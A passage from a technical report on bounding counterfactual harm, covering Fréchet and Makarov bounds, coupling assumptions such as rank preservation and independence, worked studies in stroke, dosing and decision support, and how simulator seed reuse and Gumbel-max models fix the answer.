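Kallus also examines a policy that gives each group whichever action has the better average outcome for it. Data of this kind can never rule out that this policy harms nobody compared with the opposite policy, but they usually can't confirm it either. In the two-group example, treating everyone is the best policy by this standard, but it could still kill up to 5% of patients who would otherwise have lived.

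In practice, the risks for each group are estimates, often from a machine-learning model. Kallus's method is designed so that when these estimates are poor, the estimated bounds on harm tend to be too wide but still valid, though his guarantee does not cover every possible combination of errors.

Applying the bounds to subgroups separately can make them much tighter. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) gives an example in which 68% of patients who take a drug recover, compared with 54% of those who don't. But more men take the drug, and men recover more often whether or not they take it. Within each sex, recovery is less common with the drug than without it, at 88% compared with 98% for men and 1% compared with 11% for women. The same bounds, with recovery and non-recovery exchanged, limit the share of patients who recover only because of the drug. If sex is used only to correct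 the overall effects, the upper limit is 0.297. Applying the bounds to men and women separately lowers it to about 0.015, which the paper rounds to 0.01.

For a person whose group is known, the group's own range is the right one. In another example from Mueller and colleagues, patients have one of two ancestries, and a vaccine saves between 55% and 75% of people with one and at most 25% of people with the other. The average of these ranges, 27.5% to 50%, is right only for someone whose ancestry is unknown.

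Data on what happens after the action can also tighten the bounds, if we know where it fits in the causal chain. Mueller and colleagues describe a drug that can affect recovery only by changing whether the patient has acute inflammation. Half of patients recover with the drug and half without it, so H could be as high as 0.5. But only 10% have inflammation with the drug, and 10% without it. The drug can therefore cause inflammation in at most 10% of patients and prevent it in at most another 10%. It cannot change the outcome for anyone else, and the upper bound on H falls to 0.1. This requires the strong assumption that the drug has no other way of affecting recovery.

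### Outcomes that come in degrees

Many outcomes, such as pain, income or the severity of a disability, vary in degree. Let Y now be a number that is higher for worse outcomes. A person's loss is Y_a − Y_ā if that difference is positive and zero otherwise.

The average loss depends on how the outcomes pair up. Suppose three patients have severities of 1, 5 and 9 with a drug and 2, 4 and 6 without it, but nobody knows which values belong to the same patient. If the patients keep the same rank order, the pairs are (1, 2), (5, 4) and (9, 6), and the losses are 0, 1 and 3. If the order reverses, the pairs are (1, 6), (5, 4) and (9, 2), and the losses are 0, 1 and 7. The losses total 4 in the first case and 8 in the second, and every other pairing gives a total within this range.

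This holds in general, and the reason goes back to the bounds for yes-or-no outcomes. Choose a threshold t and call any severity above it bad. A patient whose severity rises from 3 to 7 because of the action is harmed at every threshold from 3 up to 7, a stretch of length 4, which equals her loss. The expected loss is therefore the probability of harm at each threshold, added up over all thresholds. With r_a(t) and r_ā(t) as the chances of a severity above t under each action,

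∫ max(0, r_a(t) − r_ā(t)) dt ≤ expected loss ≤ ∫ min(r_a(t), 1 − r_ā(t)) dt.

Pairing the severities under the two actions in the same rank order attains the lower bound at every threshold at once, and pairing them in reverse order attains the upper bound. If severity is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under both actions, the expected loss can be anything from 0 to 0.25.

The probability that the action makes someone worse off at all, P(Y_a > Y_ā), has different limits, known as Makarov bounds. Anyone with a severity above t under the action and no higher than t under the default is worse off, whatever t is. Anyone with a severity of t or lower under the action and t or higher under the default is not. Choosing the most informative threshold for each end gives

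max_t {P(Y_a > t) − P(Y_ā > t)} ≤ P(Y_a > Y_ā) ≤ 1 − max_t {P(Y_ā ≥ t) − P(Y_a > t)},

where max_t stands for the largest value over all thresholds, or the value approached if none attains it. Kallus proves a version that averages over groups with the same recorded traits.

The bounds on the probability of harm can be much less informative than those on expected loss. If severity is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under both actions, the probability of harm can be anywhere from 0 to nearly 1. An action might make 99% of people worse off by 0.01 and the remaining 1% better off by 0.99, which leaves the overall distribution unchanged and gives an expected loss of only about 0.01. If instead the people with the lowest severity under one action have the highest under the other, only half are worse off, but the expected loss is 0.25. The pairing that harms the most people therefore doesn't produce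 the largest expected loss, so a safety specification has to state whether it limits the probability of harm or the expected loss.

### A stroke trial

Mandel and Rodan (2026), in *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence*, applied bounds of this kind to a real trial that randomly assigned 500 patients with acute ischaemic stroke to usual care, either alone or with a treatment inside the blocked artery. Doctors scored each patient's disability after 90 days on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The original analysis found a clear benefit, with a larger share of treated patients scoring at or below every cut-off on the scale.

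The share of patients for whom the treatment is not harmful nevertheless lies anywhere between 0.378 and 1. The lower figure comes from using a score of 4 as the threshold. With the treatment, 73.4% of patients scored 4 or better, and without it, 64.4% scored 4 or worse. These percentages add up to 137.8%, so at least 37.8% of patients must belong to both groups, which means they do no worse with the treatment than without it. No other threshold guarantees more. The treatment could therefore leave anywhere from none to 62% of patients worse off. The share who benefit lies between 0.155 and 0.790.

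The range is narrower for deaths alone. The death rate was 21.0% with the treatment and 22.1% without it, so at most 21% of all patients would die with the treatment but survive without it. The 62% also includes patients who would end up only one step lower on the scale.

Mandel and Rodan show that a shortcut researchers have suggested for narrowing such ranges is invalid. When the same patients tend to do well with and without treatment, the shortcut calculates the shares as though the two outcomes were independent and uses the results as lower bounds. In the stroke trial, it would imply that at least 67% of patients are not harmed and at least 49% benefit. But the shortcut fails for a treatment that does nothing. Each patient's outcome is then the same with and without treatment, which is the strongest possible positive association, and nobody benefits. Yet on a three-point scale with equally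 common scores, the shortcut would imply that at least a third of patients benefit.

They propose a condition that does justify the calculation, but consider it too strong for many settings. A weaker version, applied only to patients who would have done fairly well under usual care, raises the lower bound on the share not harmed to 0.512 and the lower bound on the share who benefit to 0.224. This weaker version seems medically plausible, but no trial can test it.

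### How many cases the bounds require

All of these bounds assume the risks are known, but a real study has to estimate them. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculated how many people are needed to estimate the Tian–Pearl bounds on H to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The worst case requires 1,921 people in a trial and the same number in a survey. An earlier method required 6,147.

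Cheng and colleagues tested this on two simulated models, repeating each study 1,000 times. The estimates scattered widely with 120 people in each sample but clustered tightly around the true bounds with 1,921. They suggest that about 500 may be enough in practice, because the average error was already small at that size. However, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that average, so a single study of 500 could be further off.

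Mueller and Pearl's example has 2,000 trial participants and 2,000 survey participants of each sex. By the worst-case formula, real data of that size would leave a margin of almost 5 percentage points around the 21% of men harmed. Larger samples would reduce this margin but would not narrow the bounds themselves.

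## Which assumptions about mechanisms give a single answer?

An assumption about the mechanism behind the outcomes can narrow H from a range of values to a single number. To do so, it must specify how a patient's outcome under the action relates to her outcome under the default.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity means that an action can change outcomes in only one direction. Tian and Pearl study the version that epidemiologists call "no prevention", in which exposure to a risk factor never saves anyone. Everybody who would have the bad outcome under the default then has it under the action too, and the people harmed make up the rest of r_a:

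H = r_a − r_ā.

This assumption is plausible for a poison, but it can't be true of the two treatments in the running example. They lower the risk of death, so the formula would give a negative number.

The opposite assumption is that the action never makes anyone worse off, so H = 0. It holds for treatment 1 but not for treatment 2, although both have the same death rate.

No prevention also gives a single value for PN, the probability of necessity:

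PN = (P(Y = 1) − r_ā) / P(a, Y = 1).

Without confounding, this equals the earlier lower bound, 1 − r_ā/r_a. Epidemiologists often report it under names such as "attributable fraction". Tian and Pearl object that it measures attribution only if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents a case.

Confounding can greatly change the estimate of PN. Suppose a chemical never prevents illness, and half of a population is exposed to it. Of the exposed, 40% fall ill, compared with 30% of the unexposed. Comparing the two groups directly gives a PN of 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.25. But if an experiment shows that only 20% of the whole population would fall ill without exposure, then the exposed half would have had a 10% risk without it, since the average of 10% and 30% is 20%. PN is then 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.

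### Rank preservation

Rank preservation applies to outcomes on a numerical scale, such as severity of illness. It means that each patient has the same rank among all patients whichever action they receive. If a patient's severity is at the 90th percentile under the action, it would also be at the 90th percentile under the default. For a severity y that varies continuously, the counterfactual severity is

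y_ā = Q_ā(F_a(y)),

where F_a(y) is the share of patients with a severity of y or less under the action, and Q_ā(p) is the severity below which a share p of patients fall under the default.

To use the idea for death and survival, rank patients by frailty. With r_a = 0.2 and r_ā = 0.5, the frailest 20% die with the drug and the frailest 50% die without it. Everyone in the smaller group is also in the larger one, so H = 0. In general,

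H = max(0, r_a − r_ā),

and the Gumbel-max model, a common recipe for simulating random choices, gives the same answer when there are only two outcomes.

Rank preservation is plausible when one trait determines how well patients do under both actions. This might be roughly true of two ways of performing the same operation, if general frailty determines who survives. Rank preservation fails when one action has its own risk, as treatment 2 does, because the allergy is unrelated to how ill the patient is.

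Ranks could also reverse, so that the patients who do best under one action do worst under the other. H then reaches its maximum, min(r_a, 1 − r_ā), which is 0.2 in the example. A drug that stimulates the immune system might come close to reversing ranks if it rescued patients with weak immune responses and endangered those with strong ones.

### Independence

The two outcomes are independent if knowing what happened to a patient under the action tells us nothing about what would have happened to her under the default. Then

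H = r_a(1 − r_ā),

which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in the example. Treatment 2 satisfies this condition because the model makes allergy independent of robustness. Richens and colleagues think that people make the same assumption when they treat the risks in a clinical trial as a measure of harm. If a patient dies after treatment, her chance of having lived without it is taken to be the survival rate in the untreated group.

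Independence fails whenever the same trait affects both outcomes. For example, if half of patients die whether or not they take an inert pill, the formula gives H = 0.25, although the pill harms nobody.

The answer also depends on which traits the independence assumption conditions on, so anyone who assumes independence has to specify them. In the earlier example with two equally large groups, nobody in the first group dies with the treatment, while in the second group 40% die with it and 90% without it. If outcomes with and without treatment are independent within each group, the harmed shares are 0 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so H is 0.02 overall. If they are independent across the whole population, H is 0.1.

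Richens and colleagues show that a model with independent outcomes can reproduce any set of risks, since each action can have its own noise. They then change the coupling while keeping the risks fixed, which makes H equal to r_a(1 − r_ā) + φ. In the example, φ can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1.

This freedom leads to a result about the objectives that AI systems pursue. Two actions can have the same expected utility, with the first doing more harm in one environment and the second doing more harm in another, even though the outcome statistics are the same in both environments. An objective that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome ranks the actions the same way in both environments, so it allows needless harm in at least one of them. The result requires only mild conditions on what the user values, and it holds even if the system retrains in the new environment.

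### One pair of risks, three answers

With r_a = 0.2 and r_ā = 0.5, these assumptions correspond to the three populations compared earlier. The last column assumes no confounding.

| Assumption | H | Share saved | PN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The action never harms, or rank preservation | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Independence | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reversed ranks | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

If a specification allows at most 5% of patients to die who would otherwise have lived, the treatment passes under the assumptions in the first row and fails under the others.

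Rank preservation always gives the lowest value of H consistent with the risks, because its formula is the lower Fréchet bound. A safety argument that relies on it is therefore the most optimistic one available. Even before anyone collects data, rank preservation implies that if an action lowers the risk of death at all, it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived.

Other couplings would only raise the estimate of harm, so relying on the lowest value is cautious for a claimant in court but incautious for a developer who wants to show that a system is safe.

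Assuming that an action never makes anyone worse off is an even weaker argument for its safety, because it assumes the conclusion. Someone may have good independent grounds for the assumption, such as knowing that a drug is either active or inert, but then those grounds are the evidence of safety and the calculation adds nothing.

For outcomes on a scale, rank preservation gives the lowest expected loss, but it may not give the fewest people worse off. The three patients in the earlier example have severities of 1, 5 and 9 with a drug and 2, 4 and 6 without it. If ranks are preserved, the drug makes two patients worse off, with a total loss of 4. If the pairs are instead (1, 2), (5, 6) and (9, 4), the drug makes only one patient worse off, but that patient loses 5.

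### Additive noise and invertible mechanisms

With additive noise, the outcome is an average for each action plus a disturbance that stays the same for a given person:

Y_a = μ_a + ε and Y_ā = μ_ā + ε.

The disturbance cancels in the comparison, so everyone's outcome changes by μ_a − μ_ā. If higher values are worse, the expected loss is max(0, μ_a − μ_ā), and the action harms either everybody or nobody. Assuming the same change for everyone is plausible for a fixed fee, but the assumption fails for most drugs, which help some patients more than others.

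A more flexible version multiplies the disturbance by a positive number σ_a that depends on the action. The outcome is then μ_a + σ_a·ε, so effects can differ between people. Each person still has the same rank under either action, so this version also gives the lowest expected loss that the two distributions allow.

Both are examples of an invertible, or bijective, mechanism, in which each value of the noise produces a different outcome under any given action. Observing the outcome therefore reveals the noise exactly. If the functions f_a and f_ā give the outcome from the noise U, the counterfactual outcome is

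y_ā = f_ā(f_a⁻¹(y)),

and the expected loss is the average of max(0, f_a(U) − f_ā(U)).

Invertibility isn't enough, because the functions also have to be known. In the earlier example with Y_a = U, both candidates for the default, U and 1 − U, are invertible but give different counterfactual outcomes. If the noise is a single number and the outcome varies continuously with it, the only ambiguity left is whether ranks stay the same or reverse. Outcomes with several dimensions, such as a position and a speed, leave many more possibilities.

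Invertibility rarely holds for an outcome with only two values. It would limit the noise to two values as well, so the risks under the two actions would have to be equal or add up to 1, which rules out risks of 0.2 and 0.5, for example.

### A fully known mechanism

If the functions and the noise distribution are both known, H can be calculated without any of these shortcuts. It is the total probability of the noise values that produce a bad outcome under the action and a good one under the default. This calculation gave the figures of 0 and 0.1 for the two treatments.

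We rarely have such knowledge in medicine, but we come close in some financial decisions. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has an investment whose return averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

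If the assistant's trades don't move the market, we can calculate what Alice would have gained or lost under one action from her result under another. For example, if she would have lost $100, multiplying her investment by 20 makes her lose $2,000. The expected harm of multiplying her investment by 20 is about $158, while the $10 trade never harms her. An assistant that gives harm enough extra weight, about 12 times or more, chooses the $10 trade. An assistant that instead penalises the variance of her return never chooses it, because it treats ordinary market losses as though it had caused them.

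### The drug-dose model

The study of the antipsychotic aripiprazole shows how much can depend on a coupling. Richens and colleagues modelled a patient's improvement, in points on a symptom scale, as

Y_d = μ(d) + g(d)·ε + ε₀,

where d is the dose, μ(d) is the average effect, and ε and ε₀ are random. The random terms stay the same for a patient at every dose. At zero dose, μ and g are both zero, so comparing a dose with no drug leaves μ(d) + g(d)·ε. The term ε₀ cancels, and the model doesn't need its size to calculate harm. With ε normally distributed, the expected harm is

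g·φ(μ/g) − μ·Φ(−μ/g),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

The most effective dose was 19.3 mg a day. Subtracting 100 times the harm from the improvement lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. The study reports a 90% reduction in harm, which occurs at about 16.3 mg with the published parameters.

The amounts of harm behind that percentage are tiny. At 19.3 mg, the formula gives an average improvement of 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. A 90% reduction lowers the harm to 0.0005 points, but it also lowers the average improvement by about 0.2 points. Moving the dose by 2 mg required a weight as large as 100.

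The harm is so small partly because of the data. *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016) combined the average results of five trials, so its coefficients vary between trials, not between patients. The harm model uses this variation as though it described how differently patients respond to the drug. Differences between patients within a trial arm were much larger, with standard deviations of about 18 to 29 points, but the harm model assigns them to ε₀, which cancels.

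Suppose instead that ε₀ has a standard deviation of 20 points and is independent from one dose to another. The distribution of outcomes at each dose stays the same, so this version fits the trial data equally well. But the expected harm becomes about 7 points at both 19.3 mg and 16.3 mg, so the 90% reduction disappears, and more than a third of patients do worse with the drug than without it.

Complete independence is no more believable than a disturbance that never changes, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. The study shows how to calculate harm once someone has chosen a coupling, but I don't think it gives a reason to prescribe a lower dose.

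### Decision support that limits an expert's choices

The other worked study, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024), examines systems that help experts classify images. The system shows an expert a shortlist of possible labels, called a prediction set, and requires her to choose from it. Shortlists can raise average accuracy, but they cause harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. In this report's terms, using the system is the action and working alone is the default.

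A threshold between 0 and 1 controls the length of the shortlist. At 0 the shortlist contains only the classifier's top choice, and at 1 it contains every label, so the expert is in effect working alone.

The study considers two forms of monotonicity. Each compares a list of labels that contains the correct one with a longer list that includes all the same labels.

- Counterfactual monotonicity: an expert who would succeed with the longer list would also succeed with the shorter one, with everything else about the case held fixed.
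- Interventional monotonicity: for any given image, the probability of success with the shorter list is at least as high as with the longer one.

Counterfactual monotonicity identifies H. If the correct label is on the shortlist, an expert who would be right alone is still right. If it is missing, she has to be wrong. Therefore

H = P(the expert is right alone, and the shortlist omits the correct label).

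Researchers can estimate this without deploying the system, using the answers experts give alone and the shortlists the system would have shown them. But the assumption could fail, because a shortlist might draw an expert's attention to a wrong label she would not otherwise have considered. No experiment can rule this out, because it depends on how one expert would answer the same case both with and without the shortlist.

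Experiments can check interventional monotonicity, but this assumption only bounds H. The lower bound is the formula above. The upper bound adds the probability that the expert would be wrong working alone and the shortlist includes the correct label. This is an upper bound because, when the correct label is on the shortlist, harmed cases can't outnumber the errors made with the system, and those errors are no more common than errors made alone.

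The lower bound needs no assumption about experts, since nobody can choose a label that isn't on the list. Counterfactual monotonicity sets H equal to this lower bound, so the single answer it gives is again the most favourable one.

The upper bound can be very loose. When the list includes every label, the system changes nothing and H is zero, but the upper bound equals the experts' error rate. For the noisiest images in the main tests, simulated experts modelled on real participants were right 77.1% of the time when working alone, which puts the upper bound at about 23%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their bounds is often large.

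Their main experiments assume counterfactual monotonicity. One dataset contains 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone on noisy images with 16 possible labels. Another contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used shortlists. The researchers limited the rate of harm to 1% or 5% and used a tenth of the images to find thresholds that met each limit. Their rule adds one imaginary harmful case to this sample before comparing its rate of harm with the limit, to account for the next, unseen case.

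Every system that removed any labels did some harm. The thresholds the method selected usually kept harm within the limit on the other images, but the method often rejected thresholds that would also have been acceptable. With a limit of 1%, the most accurate systems did too much harm to qualify.

These harm rates are lower bounds, so the finding that shortlists do harm holds even if monotonicity fails, but a claim that harm stays below 1% depends on that assumption.

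### By which route did the harm come?

An action can harm someone by one route and benefit them by another, and the two effects can offset each other. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Alice, who steals $1 from Bob. If she hadn't, another thief, Eve, would have stolen $2. Alice has left Bob better off than he would have been, so the total harm is zero. If we hold fixed that Eve steals nothing, Bob would have kept his money without Alice's theft, so the direct harm is $1. Both figures are exact because the story specifies the whole mechanism.

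In most real cases the mechanism is unknown. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, study an action that affects an outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable M. For a cancer drug, M might be its toxicity. Let Y(a, M(ā)) be the patient's outcome if she took the drug but its toxicity stayed at the level she would have had without it. With higher values of Y again being worse,

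- direct harm is P(Y(a, M(ā)) > Y(ā, M(ā))), the share of patients whom the drug would harm even if it didn't change toxicity;
- indirect harm is P(Y(a, M(a)) > Y(a, M(ā))), the share whom the change in toxicity makes worse off.

These shares don't add up to the total harm. Yan and colleagues give an example in which the direct route harms half of a population and benefits the other half, while the indirect route has an equal and opposite effect on each person. Direct harm and indirect harm are each 0.5, but nobody is worse off overall.

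Measuring harm by route requires more assumptions than measuring total harm. A trial never observes a patient who takes a drug but has the toxicity she would have had without it, so it doesn't directly give even the distribution of Y(a, M(ā)). To calculate that distribution, Yan and colleagues assume that, among people with the same recorded traits, no hidden factor influences both the action and what follows it, or both the intermediate variable M and the outcome. The second condition must hold even across hypothetical worlds, between the outcome under one action and the intermediate variable under the other. They also need the relevant values of M to occur under both actions. They can then combine the outcomes at each value of M under the action with the frequency of those values under the default, both of which are observable.

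All this gives only the separate distributions, not their coupling. Direct and indirect harm, like total harm, can therefore only be bounded without a further assumption such as rank preservation. In one of the paper's simulations, the true indirect harm was 0.223, but even knowing the distributions exactly narrowed it only to between 0.177 and 0.797.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered low-income families vouchers to help them move to less poor neighbourhoods. On average, adults' mental health improved. M was the poverty of the families' neighbourhoods, and they counted any increase in psychological distress as harm.

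| Type of harm | Estimated range | Range allowing for sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.319 to 0.459 | 0.274 to 0.542 |
| Indirect | 0.042 to 0.935 | 0 to 0.969 |
| Total | 0.337 to 0.482 | 0.310 to 0.517 |

The paper concludes that the offer harmed at least 27% of participants by routes other than neighbourhood poverty. I would treat this figure with caution because it depends heavily on the statistical method. A simpler estimator in the same study put the lower limit for this direct harm at only 12.2%. The experiment also randomised only the offer of a voucher, and families who received one still chose whether and where to move. If something unrecorded, such as a recent illness, affected both that choice and their later distress, the split between direct and indirect harm would be wrong even if the range for total harm were right.

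## Does rerunning a simulator with the same random seed settle the matter?

A simulator seems to offer a direct way to find out whether an action did harm. Most simulators produce chance events with a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so one can save the seed, change the action, run the program again with the same random numbers, and compare the two outcomes.

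Rerunning a simulator with the same seed but a different action gives a definite answer about the program. If the event in question was itself a run of the program, such as a loss in a computer game, the rerun shows what would have happened. A real patient has no seed, so to learn about her from a simulator, one has to find random numbers that reproduce her recorded outcome and reuse them with the other action. The answer then depends on how the code turns random numbers into events.

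### How the code pairs outcomes

Suppose three programmers each write a simulator of a drug in which the risk of death is 0.2 with the drug and 0.5 without it. The random number generator draws uniformly between 0 and 1, and u is the first number it draws.

- Ann's program says that a treated patient dies if u is below 0.2 and an untreated patient dies if u is below 0.5. Everyone who dies with the drug would also die without it, so H = 0.
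- Ben uses the same two rules, but his program first checks whether a treated patient gets a harmless rash. The check uses up u, so a treated patient's survival depends on the second random number and an untreated patient's on the first. The two outcomes are independent, and H = 0.1.
- Cara's program says that a treated patient *lives* if u is below 0.8 and an untreated patient *dies* if u is below 0.5. A treated patient dies only if u is at least 0.8, and with that number she would have lived untreated, so H = 0.2.

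All three programs predict the death rates perfectly, and their values of H span the whole range that those rates allow. None of the programmers meant to take a position on who would have lived without the drug. Ben added a detail about rashes, and Cara tested for survival where Ann tested for death.

With more than two outcomes, even the order in which they are listed can matter. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another action. A common way to simulate this is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and see which segment the random number u falls in. The programmer has to choose an order for the segments.

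| Outcome | Order 1, 2, 3, 4: action taken | Order 1, 2, 3, 4: other action | Order 1, 2, 4, 3: action taken | Order 1, 2, 4, 3: other action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | none | 0 to 0.25 | none |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. Then u must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, whether the programmer listed the categories as 1, 2, 3, 4 or as 1, 2, 4, 3. Under the other action, a number in that range gives outcome 3 with the first order and outcome 4 with the second.

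The effect on harm can be just as large. Suppose outcome 3 is death, the others are different degrees of recovery, and the other action is the default. The risk of death is then 0.3 under the action and 0.25 under the default, so H can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 0.3, because nobody who dies under the action would have died under the default. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 gives 0.05.

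### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag find one of these answers unreasonable. The other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so it seems odd that a patient with outcome 2 would have had outcome 3 instead. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule this out. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the action taken and p′_i its probability under the other action. If outcome i occurred, then a different outcome j could have occurred under the other action only if

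p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i.

The outcome can change from i to j only if the other action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it does the probability of i. In the example, the factors for the four outcomes are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so a patient with outcome 2 could have had outcome 4 instead, but not outcome 3.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome its own random number u_i, converts that number to g_i = −log(−log u_i), which follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and selects the outcome with the largest log p_i + g_i. It reproduces any set of probabilities exactly and doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes. To compute the counterfactual, one keeps the g_i that fit the observed outcome and replaces p_i with p′_i.

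We can also describe the same model as a race. Outcome i finishes at time E_i/p_i, where E_i = −log u_i, and the first outcome to finish is the one that happens. If i won the recorded race, then E_i/p_i was smaller than E_j/p_j. For j to win the rerun, E_j/p′_j must be smaller than E_i/p′_i. Both can be true only if p′_j/p_j is larger than p′_i/p_i, which is the stability condition.

With two outcomes, counterfactual stability reduces to monotonicity. If the other action raises the risk of death, it multiplies the probability of death by more than 1 and the probability of survival by less than 1, so everyone who died would also have died under that action. If it lowers the risk, everyone who lived would still have lived. *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models* (Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel, 2026) shows that the race between two outcomes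 is equivalent to comparing a single uniform random number with the risk, as Ann's program does.

A Gumbel-max simulator therefore assigns the lowest possible harm whenever the only possible outcomes are life and death, as rank preservation does. For treatment 2, it gives H = 0 instead of 0.1.

With more than two outcomes, stability no longer determines the answer. In the four-outcome example, Gumbel-max gives a patient who had outcome 2 about a 77% chance of the same outcome under the other action and about a 23% chance of outcome 4. But for this pair of actions, the order 1, 2, 4, 3 also satisfies stability and makes outcome 4 certain. Another stable coupling, which keeps as many patients as possible in the same category, makes outcome 2 certain.

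The Gumbel-max answer also depends on how finely the programmer divides the outcomes. If outcome 3 is death, the model gives H ≈ 0.09 with four categories. If the programmer merges the three degrees of recovery into one "alive" category, the model gives H = 0.05, even though the patients and their risks of death are the same.

### What the choice rests on

The case for Gumbel-max rests on the intuition that an outcome shouldn't change without a reason. Oberst and Sontag say that data can't distinguish their model from any other that produces the same probabilities. They claim only that it may be realistic in some settings.

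The experiment in "Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models" depends little on the coupling. It simulated 1,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on their records after removing all information about glucose and diabetes. Standard methods estimated that the new policy was better than the one that had produced the records, but it was much worse. The Gumbel-max reruns gave equally optimistic results on average, because the error was in the learned transition probabilities.

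The reruns still helped to find the fault. In 10% of the histories, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved her. A reviewer who read one such patient's full chart found that the policy would have stopped treatment while her glucose was dangerously low. A wrong coupling might have sent the reviewer to less useful charts, but the evidence against the policy came from the chart. If someone used the reruns to argue that a policy harms nobody, the argument would depend partly on the coupling being correct.

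In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of mechanism as an optimisation problem. Any mechanism that reuses its noise defines a coupling, so they train a flexible family of mechanisms on a chosen criterion while holding the probabilities under each action fixed. They prove that Gumbel-max doesn't always make the outcomes under two actions agree as often as possible, although its rate of agreement is at least half the maximum. They also prove that, with three outcomes, no single mechanism achieves the maximum for every pair of distributions.

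One of their criteria is low variance in the estimated effect of a treatment. This is useful for estimating an average effect, because the average is the same under every coupling and low variance means that fewer simulated runs are needed. It is a poor guide to harm. With two outcomes and d = r_a − r_ā, the variance of the effect across patients is

2H − d − d².

The risks determine d, so the mechanism with the lowest variance also has the lowest H. A developer who picks a mechanism for its low variance therefore also assumes the least harm that the risks allow.

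Sinnott and colleagues choose the noise according to the type of outcome. They use a single threshold for yes-or-no outcomes and a Gumbel race for unordered categories. For ordered categories, such as grades of credit risk, a hidden score plus a random disturbance determines the grade, and they reuse that disturbance for the other action, which preserves ranks.

They tested these choices on artificial models whose true counterfactuals they knew. Using the race on ordered categories roughly tripled the counterfactual error, though it fit the observed data about as well as the right choice did. More training data brought the fitted equation closer to the truth, but the counterfactual error levelled off instead of falling to zero. The opposite mistake, imposing an order on unordered categories, worsened the fitted equation, so researchers have some chance of noticing it.

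These results show how serious the consequences of a wrong coupling can be, but not that real outcomes with a natural order come from a single shared disturbance. Death and survival have an obvious order, yet treatment 2 doesn't preserve patients' ranks.

### Decisions over many steps

Most treatments involve a series of decisions. A standard model of such a series is a Markov decision process. At each step, a patient or machine is in one of a set of states, a decision-maker chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. Each step also has a reward, such as a positive number for recovery or a negative one for death.

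A counterfactual replay of such a process infers the noise at every recorded step and reuses it with different actions. After the first changed action, the simulated patient may be in a different state from the real one. The mechanism then has to specify how the same noise would have acted on a patient in that other state, so it has to couple outcomes across states as well as across actions.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate bounds instead of choosing one mechanism. In principle this means searching over every rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. With only 10 states and 2 actions there are 10²⁰ such rules. Lally and colleagues prove that the search reduces to short formulas. Let q be the probability of the transition that actually occurred and p the ordinary probability of some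 transition from another state or under another action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that second transition lies between

max(0, (p + q − 1)/q) and min(1, p/q).

These are the Fréchet bounds divided by q. They are narrow when the process is predictable. If p and q are both 0.9, the counterfactual probability is between 0.89 and 1, but if both are 0.4, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

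Wide ranges accumulate over many steps, so by default the method adds two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability. The second, which Lally and colleagues call counterfactual monotonicity, is that an outcome that occurred can't have a counterfactual probability lower than its ordinary probability, and an outcome that was possible but didn't occur can't have a higher one.

They motivate this second assumption with a process that moved from state 0 to state 1. It could also have stayed in state 0 or moved to state 2, each with a probability of 0.3. From state 1, the ordinary probabilities of moving to states 0 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.6. The observed move seems to carry no information about which of these would have followed from state 1, yet Gumbel-max changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Counterfactual monotonicity keeps them at 0.4 and 0.6. Without either assumption, both could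 be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The method then searches for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case the bounds allow. Lally and colleagues compared this policy with one derived from Gumbel-max in five settings: two versions of a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid danger, one fairly predictable (p = 0.9) and one much less so (p = 0.4); the sepsis simulator; a navigation task called Frozen Lake; and an aircraft control task. The values below are worst-case rewards averaged over 100 recorded paths, and the widths are the average gaps between the upper and lower bounds.

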